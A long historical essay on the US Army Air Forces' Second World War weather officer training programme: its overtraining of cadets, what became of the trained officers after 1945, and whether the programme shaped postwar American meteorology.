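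Rumours had reached the colleges first. B students who were about to graduate wrote to friends elsewhere that officers were encouraging them to consider aircrew training. Worried commanders of the college detachments asked higher headquarters or the UMC what was happening, and learned only that all classes would continue to their scheduled end. The training staff knew nothing more, but the students wanted to know whether they would become weather officers.

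The screening board's visits raised most students' spirits, and so did the news that everyone in the September B class had received an assignment he liked. But some students whom the AAF had accepted as aircrew cadets asked why they could not leave at once. An earlier rule forbade it, because the weather service had wanted to keep its trainees. The board had to enforce the rule but reported to headquarters that it was now hard to justify.

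Some students never got over the disappointment, and a few tried to fail. Most detachments reported that the standard of work fell sharply and never fully recovered, and the UMC's examinations showed the same decline. At Denison University in Ohio, someone wrote on a blackboard that 7 December 1941 and 25 September 1943, the day of the board's visit, would live in infamy.

The C course also appears to have lost many students before graduation. The four universities that joined it in March 1943 had 1,084 students between them that spring, but the class that graduated the following March, presumably the same group, had 606. Failures and transfers for other reasons would explain some of the difference, since a quarter of the students at Reed had failed the quarterly examinations.

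The board reported that some of the men it met had no wish to fight, some thought of themselves as an intellectual elite whom the Army should keep out of combat, and some saw the war as a chance for a free education. These descriptions may be harsher than the men deserved, because they come from officers who were trying to persuade the students to accept other work. The AAF had itself recruited the men by advertising college courses and a commission.

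Detachment commanders held meetings to appeal to the students' patriotism, and in November the UMC called a conference in Chicago on morale. Some colleges had begun to make the course more general because most students would never work in meteorology. The AAF and the UMC discouraged this, so students continued to study vector calculus even when the AAF was going to make them radio operators or mechanics. The programme's last students, the 32 cadets who had won a second chance at Chanute, finished on 18 November 1944.

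### Was it a costly blunder?

The official history calls the overtraining a "costly blunder", though it also credits the programme with promptly meeting the needs of a fast-growing weather service. The causes it lists include staff officers who were new to the field, a mistaken idea of how to organise weather services in combat zones, competition for able recruits, and the size and complexity of the AAF's expansion.

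In 1943 a weather officer answered Giles's criticism by saying that wars were lost through shortages, not overages. He had a point, because a bomber group without a competent forecaster could lose crews to predictable weather, while an unneeded forecaster could do other work. But his reply didn't account for how scarce people with this education were. A man training for a forecasting post that did not exist was not available to maintain radar or navigate an aircraft, and he took up the time of teachers who were also wanted in the field.

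On 10 September 1943 Rossby proposed to the Chief of the Air Staff that the A course continue through the winter. The AAF could then train graduates it did not need as weather officers in navigation, flying, flight control or communications, jobs in which most people agreed that knowing meteorology was useful. The Chief of the Air Staff was inclined to approve, but the training staff objected that the plan would produce 2,350 surplus weather officers when manpower was critically short.

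The training staff was right, because thirty-three weeks of meteorology was an expensive introduction to navigation and much of it went far beyond what a navigator needed. Rossby also had an interest in the outcome, since his proposal would have kept his institute and the four other departments full. He had made the same criticism of the colleges and their preparatory courses. The weather service ran short of officers in 1946, but that was after demobilisation.

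By the autumn of 1944 the AAF had surplus pilots as well as surplus weather officers, so it took the opposite approach and kept the course alive by training pilots in meteorology. The first class began in February 1945 with 25 students, after the AAF had struggled to find qualified applicants. This kept a course ready for an emergency much more cheaply than Rossby's approach would have.

### How many officers should the AAF have planned for?

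The weather officer's argument can be made precise with a standard rule for ordering something before knowing how much of it will be needed. Suppose each missing officer costs S and each extra officer costs E. Training one more officer saves S if the need turns out to be greater than the number already trained, and wastes E if it does not. It is worth continuing as long as

S × (chance that the need is greater) > E × (chance that it is not)

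The two sides are equal when the chance of having trained enough officers is S / (S + E). If a shortage is three times as bad as a surplus, this is 3/4, so the AAF should train enough officers to have a three-in-four chance of meeting the need.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the AAF. Suppose that in late 1942 the AAF seemed equally likely to need any number of weather officers from 3,000 to 10,000, and that by autumn 1943 the range had narrowed to between 4,000 and 6,000, around Giles's estimate.

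| Cost of a missing officer compared with an extra one | Share of possible needs to cover | Number to train, late 1942 | Number to train, autumn 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | 6,500 | 5,000 |
| Three times as high | 3/4 | 8,250 | 5,500 |
| Nine times as high | 9/10 | 9,300 | 5,800 |

The weather officer was right to plan for more than the most likely need, but the rule would lead to 10,000 only if an extra officer cost nothing. The AAF trained about 6,200. On these assumptions, a sensible plan in late 1942 would have called for at least that many, but by the autumn of 1943 that was more than any plausible need. The large January 1943 class was therefore easier to justify than the October classes, unless the AAF's promise to the B students counts as a reason to hold them.

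Rossby's proposal implied that training extra officers would waste little, because the AAF could use them elsewhere. If he was right, and each extra officer was half the loss it had seemed, then a shortage was six times as bad as a surplus instead of three times. In late 1942 that would have raised the best number to train from 8,250 to 9,000. In the autumn of 1943 it would have raised the number only from 5,500 to about 5,700, which the AAF was already going to exceed.

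Planners using this rule would have to revise the range before each class started and still be able to change their plans in response. That was harder with the C course, because its students started twenty months before they could become weather officers, when the range was widest. The AAF could still move them to other work halfway through, which limited its losses. The students lost more, and a planner who counted only the AAF's losses in E would have recruited too many of them.

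## Where did the trained officers go after 1945?

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the AAF weather service had about 19,000 officers and enlisted men. Its planners were still debating what a peacetime service should look like when Japan surrendered in August. By the end of June 1946, three-quarters of the service's people had left.

| Date | Officers and enlisted men in the weather service |
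|---|---|
| May 1945, German surrender | 19,000 |
| August 1945, Japanese surrender | 17,800 |
| 31 December 1945 | 8,656 |
| 30 June 1946 | 4,196 |

The planners thought they needed 11,639 people to support the occupation forces and the AAF's long transport routes. Two years earlier, the AAF had been looking for other work for its surplus weather officers.

Stations inside the United States were short of staff even before Japan surrendered, because many forecasters were still overseas. According to the AAF Weather Service's *Weather Service Bulletin* (1945), returning men went to a unit at Goldsboro, North Carolina, for 10 to 15 days of retraining, because they had grown rusty and the domestic codes and charts had changed while they were away. The unit tried to post them near their homes. After a group of returning men voted for the idea, the unit also considered inviting speakers on civilian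 jobs.

The weather service also looked for ways to manage with fewer people. Lieutenant Colonel John Feeley's *Master Plan Forecasting* (1945) describes a trial at six Colorado stations in which one large station analysed the charts and sent detailed forecasts to the others by teletype. The officers who proposed the scheme thought it could provide good service with half the staff. If they were right, part of the wartime need for staff arose because every station drew its own maps.

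### Why the AAF could not replace them

The weather service first tried to keep officers it had already trained by asking for a share of the Regular Army commissions the AAF was granting, and to recover those it had lost to other commands since 1943. These efforts brought in some people, but the service realised that it would have to train most of the replacements.

A new 39-week weather officers' course started at Chanute Field on 22 October 1945. It took men who were already officers. Most of those outside the Regular Army had to want a permanent commission and to have completed either three years of college with a concentration in mathematics or physics, or one of the old preparatory courses. A C student whom the AAF had sent to communications training in 1944 could therefore return to meteorology if he had since become an officer and wanted an Army career.

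Few men applied for the weather course. In November 1945 the weather service estimated that it would need 1,203 officers by the following July. The AAF searched its commands for qualified and interested officers, and 19 of them entered the course. Altogether 41 volunteers were then in training. The AAF recruited almost as hard as it had during the war and reused much of the old advertising, with little effect.

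In September 1946 the weather service sent AAF headquarters a study of the problem. It calculated that even if every class were full, it would not reach its authorised strength until November 1948. It refused to lower the entry standard, and it admitted that the instructors at Chanute lacked the experience to teach at graduate level. It recommended a return to something like the wartime programme, with the government paying for college graduates who knew physics and mathematics to study meteorology, mostly at civilian universities.

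*Employment Outlook for Earth Scientists* (Taylor and Lewis 1951), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, described an oversupply of applicants for civilian forecasting jobs from 1946 to 1950. The AAF could not easily recruit them because it was offering a military career, and most of them had just left the military. A civilian who had taken the A course did not need the course at Chanute, and he could probably have stayed in the military if he had wanted to.

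The Korean War, which began in June 1950, ended the oversupply. By early 1951 the defence programme was quickly absorbing the available qualified meteorologists. Most people who had trained during the Second World War had moved into other work, and Taylor and Lewis no longer counted them as part of the labour supply. They expected the Air Force, a separate service since 1947, to call up more of its reservists as weather officers. Many of those men worked for the Weather Bureau, which would then have to replace them.

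By June 1951 officials were again discussing courses to train forecasters for the Air Force. Taylor and Lewis thought a full mobilisation would immediately require several thousand more forecasters, and that the government might have to pay for their training as it had during the last war. The wartime surplus had left the country little reserve, even though the last cadets had graduated less than seven years before.

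### How many stayed in meteorology?

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 6,200 AAF officers stayed in the field. The best evidence is two general statements. Taylor and Lewis wrote that most people with wartime training had entered other occupations by early 1951. The Advisory Committee on Weather Services, a group of eight meteorologists who reviewed the Weather Bureau, wrote in *Weather Is the Nation's Business* (1953) that most went back to the fields they had first studied, such as physics or engineering, while a number joined the Bureau or went into private practice.

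The number of jobs limits the share of trained officers who could have stayed in meteorology. The table compares the number of civilian forecasters in July 1940 with Taylor and Lewis's figures for about 1951.

| Employer | Qualified forecasters, 1940 | Professional meteorologists, about 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Bureau | 150 | 2,000 |
| Commercial airlines | 94 | 200 |
| Universities and others | 25 | 200 (full-time teachers only) |
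| Total | 269 | 2,400 |

The Bureau's 2,000 professionals probably included people whom the 1940 committee would not have called qualified forecasters, so the real growth was smaller than it looks. If AAF-trained officers had held all 2,400 jobs, 39 per cent of those officers would have been in civilian meteorology. The actual share must have been lower, because the Bureau had kept many of its older staff, the Navy had trained its own officers, and new graduates were arriving every year.

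Some officers also stayed in the Air Force. If they had filled all 1,203 posts that the weather service wanted in 1946, the upper limit on the share still in meteorology would rise to 58 per cent. If wartime officers held half of the civilian jobs and half of those military posts, about 1,800 of them, or 29 per cent, were still in meteorology. The halves are a guess, and an overall share anywhere between a fifth and a third would fit the evidence about as well.

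The Canadian figures are much better. According to CMOS Bulletin, the magazine of Canada's meteorological and oceanographic society, Canada trained about 125 meteorologists during the war in an advanced course or a master's programme, and some 90 (72 per cent) stayed for their whole careers. Of 220 people with shorter training, only about half were still in the weather service at the end of the war. Longer training may have tied people more closely to the field, but the size of the group probably mattered more, since a national weather service could find permanent posts for 125 people far more easily than American employers could for 6,200.

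It is hard to tell how many Americans left the field by choice. Many had degrees in other subjects and had taken up meteorology because of the war, so they had no particular reason to stay, but others wanted to stay and could not. The Science History Institute's *How Aviation Shaped the TV Weather Report* reports that thousands of new weather officers tried to make careers in weather, which would help explain the oversupply that Taylor and Lewis described.

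### The Weather Bureau and the airlines

The Weather Bureau was by far the largest civilian employer. The Advisory Committee on Weather Services called the Bureau's earlier salaries "notoriously low" but found that they had risen to roughly industry levels since late in the war. New recruits often worked under older men who had reached senior posts through length of service. Some of these men had taught themselves the modern methods, but the committee thought that others could not make good use of better-trained subordinates.

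Openings depended on civil service examinations, which the government held only when it needed recruits. It held none for meteorologists between 1949 and the summer of 1951, so a veteran who finished a degree in 1950 would have found the Bureau, the main employer, closed to him. By 1953, however, new graduates were turning down Bureau jobs because of low starting pay, a confusing promotion system and little work besides forecasting.

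The airlines had only about 200 meteorologists in 1951, roughly twice as many as before the war, and Taylor and Lewis did not expect the number to grow as fast as air traffic. Wartime training was also useful in jobs without the title of meteorologist. Flight dispatchers, for example, were legally required to know some meteorology to get a certificate.

Some of the men who had run the wartime services also moved into industry. Arthur Merewether, who had examined every cadet application in 1940, headed meteorology at American Airlines by 1953. Howard Orville, the Navy's representative on the Joint Meteorological Committee, was advising a manufacturer of weather instruments. Both sat on the committee that reviewed the Weather Bureau.

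### Back to university

Other veterans returned to college, many with help from the GI Bill, the 1944 law that paid for veterans' education. Before the war American universities had never awarded more than five doctorates in meteorology in a year. They awarded 8 in 1947, 12 in 1948, 21 in 1949 and 15 in 1950. In 1950 they also gave 51 master's degrees and 143 bachelor's degrees in the subject.

This was rapid growth from a tiny base. Even if former AAF weather officers had earned all 56 of those doctorates, fewer than one officer in a hundred would have had one by 1950. Taylor and Lewis concluded that the wartime programmes had not greatly increased the number of research meteorologists with graduate degrees, and that these were the meteorologists in shortest supply when mobilisation began in 1950.

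Teaching was the only part of the profession where demand grew immediately after the war. By 1950-51 thirteen universities and colleges offered degrees in meteorology or were setting up programmes, compared with the five that had taught it at a forecaster's level in 1940. Some liberal arts colleges also added a course or two. Outside the specialised departments, meteorology teachers usually also had to teach physics, mathematics or geography, so former weather officers with degrees in those subjects were well placed to get these jobs.

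### Rossby and the American Meteorological Society

Rossby was president of the American Meteorological Society in 1944 and 1945, when thousands of new meteorologists would soon need civilian work. According to the Society's *History of the AMS*, he developed the framework for its first scientific journal, the *Journal of Meteorology*.

Researchers could publish in the journal, but much of it was probably too theoretical for a graduate of the A course. Its first issue carried a paper on the theory of cyclones by Jakob Bjerknes and Jörgen Holmboe. When Bjerknes wrote about East Asian weather for the AAF Weather Service's bulletin in 1945, he added a digest of that paper because his theoretical language was "not familiar to everybody". He reduced the theory to a numbered list of "tools of reasoning". A forecaster could use one of them to judge from the curve of the air's path where the air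 would spread apart, which helps determine whether the pressure below rises or falls.

The American Meteorological Society also helped members find work by sending them a monthly list of job openings and, in 1947, publishing a booklet about careers in weather. The Society reports that it grew substantially in these years. Taylor and Lewis also found that membership of the earth science societies had risen markedly, but they warned against using membership to measure the size of a profession, because many scientists belonged to several societies and had become more willing to join them.

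None of this could create enough jobs, as the oversupply lasted until 1950. The Society had a clearer success in opening up private forecasting.

### Private forecasting

Before the war, almost nobody outside the airlines and universities made a living from private meteorology. Afterward, many former Air Force and Navy forecasters set up as consultants, selling forecasts for a client's particular needs, such as when a film company should shoot outdoors or a builder should call out his workers.

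Private forecasters could not observe the whole country's weather, so they needed the reports from the government's teletype circuits. In 1940 a committee had recommended that the Weather Bureau control who outside the government received these reports. The Bureau opened the circuits to private meteorologists only in 1946, largely because of the Society's efforts. Each consultant had to sign an agreement, which the Bureau could cancel if it thought he had broken it.

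The consultants also had to compete with free government forecasts. In March 1948 the Society brought them together with the chief of the Weather Bureau, and they agreed on six points. The Bureau would tell its offices that industrial meteorology was a legitimate business, and it would refer companies that wanted specialised forecasts to the Society and the consultants. But it never sent the six points to its field stations. Five years later the Advisory Committee on Weather Services found that the Bureau's staff were often unsure of the policy, and that cases of staff trying to win clients away from private forecasters were "by no means rare".

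The committee wanted the Bureau to stop controlling access to the teletype circuits, and it urged the Society to register professional meteorologists the way states registered doctors and engineers. Its view of the dispute was probably one-sided, since one member was vice-president of a forecasting firm, another was the Society's executive secretary, and none worked for the Bureau.

According to the committee, a few of the first consultants soon had to find other work, but the rest prospered. Taylor and Lewis wrote in 1951 that only "a few" meteorologists worked as consultants, so private forecasting could have absorbed only a small part of the wartime surplus.

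### Television

A still smaller group went into television and became the most widely known. *Weathering Heights* credits former military meteorologists with inventing the television weather report, and from about 1948 to 1952 veterans presented the weather on stations from New York to Tulsa. One of them, Harold Taft, an Air Force officer and American Airlines meteorologist, recalled that he and his colleagues had deliberately used the methods they had learned for briefing pilots.

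In a pilot briefing, the forecaster stood at a map and explained in order what the crew would meet along the route. On television he explained the next day's weather in the same way, using a simpler map that he sometimes drew on camera. *Comic Strips, Military Training, and Early TV Weather Reports* (Turner, 2009) traces the cartoons that many presenters drew to another wartime source, the comic strips that the Army and Navy had used to teach pilots about weather. Inspectors had complained in 1943 that cadets could not explain a forecast aloud. Some graduates evidently learned to do it very well, though probably more from practice with aircrews than from the course.

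Veterans soon shared television weather jobs with other presenters. In 1952 the Federal Communications Commission lifted its freeze on new stations, and many of the new ones hired cartoonists or young actresses and models to present the weather. The American Meteorological Society responded with a Seal of Approval for experienced meteorologists whose manner on screen it considered professional. According to Turner, the all-male board that judged candidates approved 95 men before it first approved a woman in 1972. Stations remained free to hire presenters without the seal, and many did.

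### The women who left and the women who stayed

Turner reports that women needed a master's degree in science before they could train for professional work in meteorology during the war, which made them better qualified than most of the men. Military rules kept them in the United States. Some forecast the weather for pilot training bases or for the blimp squadrons that hunted submarines, but most taught or did research.

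Employers pushed most of these women out of professional jobs when the men came home, though some stayed as observers or map plotters. The evidence for the Weather Bureau is mixed. *World War II*, a history by NOAA, which now includes the Bureau, describes returning employees displacing some of the women and a small group of women professionals staying on. Senesac writes that the number of women at the Bureau kept growing after 1945, but she gives no later figures. Both accounts could be true if the growth came in the clerical and junior observing jobs that most of the Bureau's women already held.

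Joanne Simpson, who had earned a master's degree while teaching cadets at Chicago, was one of the exceptions. She said that after the war people expected women like her to go home and "get behind a mop". She already had a pilot's licence when she asked to take a doctorate, but she was told that it was unsuitable for a woman because meteorologists worked at night and flew in aeroplanes.

Herbert Riehl, who had only recently finished his own doctorate, agreed to supervise her. She chose to study clouds, which most meteorologists then regarded as a result of the weather, not a cause. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, Rossby said clouds would be a good subject "for a little girl to study" because few people were interested in them. In 1949 she became the first woman in the United States to earn a doctorate in meteorology, and she later became a chief scientist at NASA. Turner's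 other example is Florence van Straten, who was a researcher for the Navy.

Women who had served in less senior posts also made careers in weather. Passport to Knowledge's *World War II and the Broadening of Opportunities* includes Bernice Ackerman, who began as an observer and flight briefer in the Navy's women's reserve. She earned a degree at Chicago in 1948 and a doctorate there in 1965, and became a leading cloud researcher. Hazel Tatro trained in the same reserve, joined the Weather Bureau in 1945 and studied at Florida State University on a Bureau scholarship. In 1964 she became the first woman to head a Weather Bureau office, in North Carolina.

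These women needed years of further study or service to reach such positions. Biographies of the few who succeeded cannot show how many others tried. In 1951 Taylor and Lewis still expected women's opportunities to be limited mostly to teaching meteorology alongside other sciences at women's colleges. They added that a few Weather Bureau jobs were "especially suited to women", and that the Bureau encouraged qualified women to apply.

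*Women in meteorology* (1982) is based on a list of 927 women who had ever worked in or near the field in the United States. The Weather Bureau alone had employed about that many women in 1945, so the list probably left out most of the wartime clerks and observers. At least 500 of the women listed were still active. Women were then earning only 4 or 5 per cent of American doctorates in meteorology, more than thirty years after Simpson earned hers.

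### Charles Anderson and the other Black officers

Charles Anderson, who had trained at Chicago and served with the weather detachment at Tuskegee, had the most distinguished scientific career of the Black weather officers. After leaving active duty he did graduate work at MIT, and in 1960 he became the first African American to receive a doctorate in meteorology. The American Meteorological Society later named an award after him.

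It is less clear how many of the other Black officers made civilian careers in meteorology. The job market was difficult even for white veterans until 1950, and the Weather Bureau, which offered most of the jobs, had employed no Black professionals before the war. The group of about fifteen men is too small to show how far the training itself opened the profession. Anderson received his doctorate fifteen years after the war. Universities awarded 56 doctorates in meteorology between 1947 and 1950, none of them to a Black student.

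## Did the training programme build postwar meteorology?

The small number of doctorates fits awkwardly with the largest claim about the programme, Turner's argument that its 6,200 trainees "swamped post-war meteorology" and dominated its new university, military and commercial organisations for decades. In his account, most American meteorologists understood the weather through experience and geography in the 1920s, and through physics and measurement by the early 1950s. He credits this change to a few outsiders, above all Rossby, who used the needs of aviation and then the war to win powerful backers. With that support, they changed how meteorologists trained and multiplied the institutions that employed them.

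Turner is almost certainly right about the numbers. Even if only a fifth of the AAF's weather officers stayed in the field, the lowest share consistent with the evidence on jobs, about 1,240 did, more than three times the 377 forecasters of 1940. Nearly all of these officers had learned the same methods from much the same curriculum.

It is harder to say whether they changed the science. A forecaster can use a physical theory for his whole career without adding to it, and several other things changed American meteorology in the same years.

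### Departments and degrees

The number of university programmes grew quickly after the war. Lewis (2010), in a history of the University of Oklahoma's meteorology department, counted twelve new departments in the United States between the end of the war and the late 1950s. Added to the five of 1940, that makes about seventeen. The number of doctorates followed a different course:

| Measure | By 1940 | 1947 to 1951 | Mid to late 1950s |
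|---|---|---|---|
| Universities teaching meteorology in depth | 5 | 13, including some still setting up | about 17 |
| Doctorates a year | 5 at most | 14 on average (1947 to 1950) | 10 on average (1953 to 1957) |

The last figure comes from Physics Today's *What the National Center for Atmospheric Research means to the atmospheric sciences* (2026). Doctorates rose when the veterans returned to university, then fell by more than a quarter even though there were more departments. One would expect this pattern if the war had sent a single wave of students through the universities and few had followed. By the mid-1950s a typical department was awarding a doctorate only every year or two.

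Veterans started some of the new departments, as one would expect from Turner's argument. Reid Bryson, a former AAF weather officer, founded the one at the University of Wisconsin in 1948, and Verner Suomi, who had taught cadets at Chicago, joined him. According to the University of Utah's *Celebrating 75 years*, Vern Hales returned from Army Air Corps service in the Pacific in 1946 and began teaching meteorology in the physics department. He built a separate department while working on a UCLA doctorate, which he finished in 1952. Donald Dickson, another Air Corps veteran, earned two degrees in Hales's department and taught there from 1957 to 1986. Utah is weaker evidence than Wisconsin because it is unclear whether Hales or Dickson had been a weather officer.

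### What the programme did for leading researchers

Several people who led American research in the 1950s and 1960s had gone through the programme, but its effect on them varied.

Edward Lorenz is the clearest case of a career the programme changed. After the war he took a doctorate in meteorology at MIT, where he had taught cadets, instead of returning to mathematics at Harvard.

Jule Charney came to meteorology through the programme as an assistant, not a cadet. He was a graduate student in mathematics at UCLA in 1941 when Jörgen Holmboe, one of the Bergen group, took him on to help with the weather officers' course. Charney learned meteorology while helping to teach it, finished his doctorate in 1946, and went on to lead the group that made the first computer forecasts. He probably learned most of his theory from Holmboe and Jakob Bjerknes, but the job that brought him to them existed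 because the cadets needed teaching.

Joseph Smagorinsky was the kind of recruit the planners of the preparatory courses had hoped for. The AAF took him out of New York University as an undergraduate and sent him to Brown University for six months of mathematics and physics, evidently the B course. He then went to MIT, where Lorenz was one of his teachers, and later directed the Weather Bureau's laboratory for computer models of the atmosphere. Norman Phillips had studied chemistry before he became an AAF weather officer. In 1956 he published the first computer model to reproduce the main features of the atmosphere's circulation.

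The programme gave Joanne Simpson, an astrophysics student, a way into meteorology and several years of experience, but it did nothing to keep her in the field once the men came back. It gave Charles Anderson, a chemist, a similar start. Both needed years of graduate study to become researchers.

This list is limited evidence because it includes only people who succeeded. It also leaves out researchers whose careers did not depend on the programme. In the 1960s, according to Physics Today, the main American centres for modelling the atmosphere on computers were UCLA, Smagorinsky's laboratory and the new National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Akira Kasahara and Warren Washington led the work at NCAR. Kasahara had trained in Japan, and Washington was eight years old when the last cadets graduated. Tetsuya Fujita, whom Byers brought to Chicago in the early 1950s and who became famous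 for his work on tornadoes, was also Japanese.

Still, the trainees on the list all came from other subjects (mathematics, chemistry and astrophysics) and would probably have done well in them without the war. The 33 weeks of training did not make any of them researchers, and all took doctorates afterwards. The programme's main service to research was therefore to bring a few very able people into a field they would otherwise have ignored. They were a tiny share of the 6,200, but there had been so little research in the field before the war that a few people could make a large difference.

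### The leaders had arrived before the war

In *Bergen South* (2005), the historian Gregory Cushman places the decisive change earlier. He writes that scientists trained in the Bergen methods took over practically all the academic centres for meteorology in the United States and Canada during the 1930s, and that Bjerknes's move to UCLA completed the process. If so, the trainees learned physical meteorology because its supporters already ran the departments. MIT News likewise attributes the transformation of American meteorology largely to Rossby.

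Cushman adds that only a few hundred of the 6,200 studied at an institution the Bergen group did not dominate, meaning Caltech. He overlooks the Army's own school at Grand Rapids and Chanute Field, where almost 2,000 cadets started the course. But that school taught the same curriculum, so his broader point still holds.

Even the Weather Bureau had begun to adopt the Bergen methods. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Byers, the Bureau put him in charge of a new air-mass analysis section in 1935, just after he had finished his doctorate under Rossby. The Bureau brought its employees to Washington in small groups for two months of practice with air masses and fronts, and by 1940 it was planning training units in five cities. It would probably have adopted the methods nationwide without the war, but retraining people a few at a time would have taken years.

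The prewar leaders and the training programme each needed the other, so they are only partly rival explanations. The Bergen group had its ideas and professorships by 1940, but it would not have had so many students without the war. Rossby had wanted an institute for theory at Chicago. The institute's first class included fifteen students from the Weather Bureau and the civil aviation authority, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Pilot program*, and it soon switched to teaching cadets. After the war the institute, by then a full department, returned to the fundamental research he had planned.

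### Observations and computers

Harper (2008), in *Weather by the Numbers*, gives the electronic computer the leading role in building postwar meteorology. Meteorologists had known for decades which physical laws govern the air, but the equations are nonlinear, so no formula gives tomorrow's weather directly. The wind carries heat and moisture, which changes the pressure, which in turn changes the wind. A forecaster has to calculate the change over a short interval, use the result to calculate the next one, and so on. People working by hand could not finish a forecast before the weather arrived.

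Harper argues that the new approach to theory and forecasting came from a combination of the computer, an observing network that the military had enlarged, and newly trained meteorologists who were comfortable with mathematics and physics. This makes sense, since computer forecasts require measurements from many heights and people who understand the equations. But the team that made the first computer forecasts was small, so the much larger group of wartime graduates probably mattered more later, when weather offices had to use computer forecasts every day and judge when to trust them.

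The observing network grew partly for reasons that had little to do with weather officers. Just before the United States entered the war, the country's 34 radiosonde stations went from one sounding a day to two. Turner also reports that the services trained more than 10,000 weather observers, whose readings from new air bases around the world led to advances in theory and forecasting.

Progress in understanding the jet stream, for example, depended on bombers that could fly high enough and a few theorists who could interpret their crews' reports, but not on thousands of forecasters. American B-29 crews returning from Japan reported winds of up to 230 miles an hour at their cruising height, which threw their bombs off target and used up their fuel. Rossby's group at Chicago connected these winds with the long waves he had studied before the war and worked out a mathematical theory of how they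 behaved.

In UCAR's *Postwar pioneers*, Richard Anthes, president of the consortium of universities that runs NCAR, described meteorology in 1945 as weak in theory, observation and forecasting, with little connection between the three. He also described the few university departments as fragmented. His organisation owed its existence to later developments, so he had some reason to portray 1945 as a low point. But if he was even roughly right, training thousands of forecasters had not yet transformed the science by 1945, the year after the last cadets graduated.

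### Who paid after the war

Comparison with the First World War helps separate the effect of training from the effect of money. After that war, the meteorologist Charles Brooks complained that the country had needed 600 meteorologists well grounded in physics and mathematics and had found only a handful. "Obviously, something had been lacking in our scientific education," he wrote, as quoted in Texas A&M University's *From weather watchers to climatologists* (2026).

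The Signal Corps had run an emergency weather school during the First World War, so soon after the war the problem had been identified and a way to address it existed. Yet nearly ten years passed before MIT started its programme, with private money. The two wartime programmes are not fully comparable, since the earlier one was much smaller and trained mostly observers. After 1918 there were also no large airlines, and the government paid for little atmospheric research. A graduate of the Signal Corps school who wanted to go further had almost nowhere to study and few job prospects.

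The federal government kept funding meteorology after 1945. Congress ordered the Thunderstorm Project, which Byers directed from Chicago. According to University of Chicago Magazine, the project could draw on a large pool of trained staff. The surplus the AAF had created helped in this case. Around 1951 the Air Force contracted with Byers's group to study clouds and whether people could make them produce rain.

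Private interest in rainmaking helped too. In 1953 Lew Douglas, a prominent Arizonan, proposed that the state university set up a cloud-seeding group, funded by local ranchers and run by the head of a commercial cloud-seeding company. Douglas asked Byers for advice. Byers thought the plan would be a tragedy for the university and arranged instead for his Chicago colleague Roscoe Braham to become the first director of a research institute there. The institute was founded mainly in the hope of bringing rain to a dry state.

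Herman (2022), in *Sunny with a chance of traffic*, compares weather forecasting with electronic car navigation. The federal government supported research on both after the Second World War. It kept funding weather research even though forecasts were not very accurate, and the research flourished. It had dropped car navigation by the early 1970s, and the field then lagged for nearly thirty years, until satellite positioning revived it. Funding cannot explain the whole difference, because weather forecasting had other advantages, including a national service legally required to produce forecasts. But the comparison makes it hard to believe that trained people alone would have kept meteorology growing.

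The timing also suggests that money explains the growth of research. The largest supply of trained people arrived in 1943 and 1944, but according to Physics Today, the number of universities receiving grants for meteorology or atmospheric science rose sixfold between 1958 and 1962, and the total amount awarded grew by more than 150 per cent between 1959 and 1963. The new departments of the late 1940s and 1950s could use that money, which is probably the strongest reason to credit the programme with part of the later growth.

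### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia also had to train forecasters quickly during the war, but neither had a research budget close to the American one afterwards. The histories of their wartime weather services cover little after the mid-1940s, so any account of meteorology in the two countries in 1960 is partly inference.

Canada had 59 meteorologists in August 1939, according to Thomas's *Metmen in Wartime* (2001). During the war its weather service gave 373 people a basic course of about fifteen weeks, and 120 went on to an advanced course of the same length. Relative to population, the basic course alone trained about two-thirds as many people as the AAF's programme. The two Canadian courses together lasted about 30 weeks, nearly as long as the A course.

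In Canada, however, the weather service did almost all the teaching. Classes moved from building to building, sometimes meeting in a museum, and the only wartime lecturer from the University of Toronto was a geographer. The university had offered a master's degree based on the Bergen methods since 1933, and 34 of the 59 meteorologists in 1939 had taken it.

The war delayed the use of those methods in Canada's public forecasts. The public forecasters still worked from experience and old maps, and aviation took every newly trained person who might have replaced them. The old forecasting office in Toronto stayed open until the spring of 1946, when the aviation offices took over its work.

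Of the about 125 Canadians who trained to the higher standard in wartime, 100 were still in meteorology in the early 1950s, and most of those never left. They must have made up a large part of the experienced staff in 1960. In 1945 some people at Trans-Canada Airlines wanted the weather service to serve only aviation, but the service's two senior officers resisted. From about 1950 the service lent meteorologists to government departments concerned with farming, forestry and other subjects, eventually filling about a dozen such posts. Canada's experience suggests that training forecasters for aviation need not lead to the neglect of agricultural climatology that *Weathering Heights* describes in the United States.

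Canada's wartime trainees also included researchers. Warren Godson took the basic course in the summer of 1942 and then the advanced course. By 1963 he was secretary general of the International Association of Meteorology and Atmospheric Physics. At least half a dozen meteorologists who left the service at the end of the war went to teach in universities. But Canada's meteorologists did not have a fully independent national society until 1967.

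Australia started training earlier. The Bureau of Meteorology's *War History of the Australian Meteorological Service* describes three courses between June 1937 and mid-1939 that trained 36 forecasters in total. Another 22 came from a class that began in March 1940. Most of these were science graduates whom the service recruited from state education departments. Classes continued until Japan surrendered. As in Canada, the weather service ran the courses. Leonard Dwyer, who had been in charge of training early in the war, was director of the Bureau in 1960.

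Australia had some well-known research by then, but part of it came from wartime radar physics rather than meteorology. Around 1961 Byers flew there for a conference on a project to increase rain and snow in the Snowy Mountains. The project's leader, E. G. Bowen, was a physicist who had worked on airborne radar during the war.

Fast training therefore gave both countries a forecasting service that could use modern methods, and at least in Canada, most of the best-trained people stayed. Fast training did not by itself create a large research profession. The American programme had a better chance of creating one because universities taught most of the cadets, and some of the instructors they hired went on to do research. But the United States was also much larger and richer, and a comparison of only three countries cannot show how much of the difference came from using universities.

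### Why there were too few researchers

In 1956, twelve years after the last cadets graduated, Weather Bureau officials were worried about a coming staff shortage. That spring the president of the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee to find ways to increase "our understanding and control of the atmosphere". Rossby was co-chairman with the physicist Lloyd Berkner, and Byers was a member. Seven of the ten original members came from outside meteorology, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller. After Rossby died in 1957, Charney joined the committee.

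The committee's interim report, the National Research Council's *Research and education in meteorology*, appeared on 25 January 1958. The National Academies says this was the first time the Academy had considered the state of research and education in the field. According to Physics Today, the committee found too few academic departments and too little money to support them. About 90 per cent of American meteorologists worked for the federal government after the war, and few worked at universities. Many people thought of meteorology as a trade, so students interested in science tended to choose other subjects.

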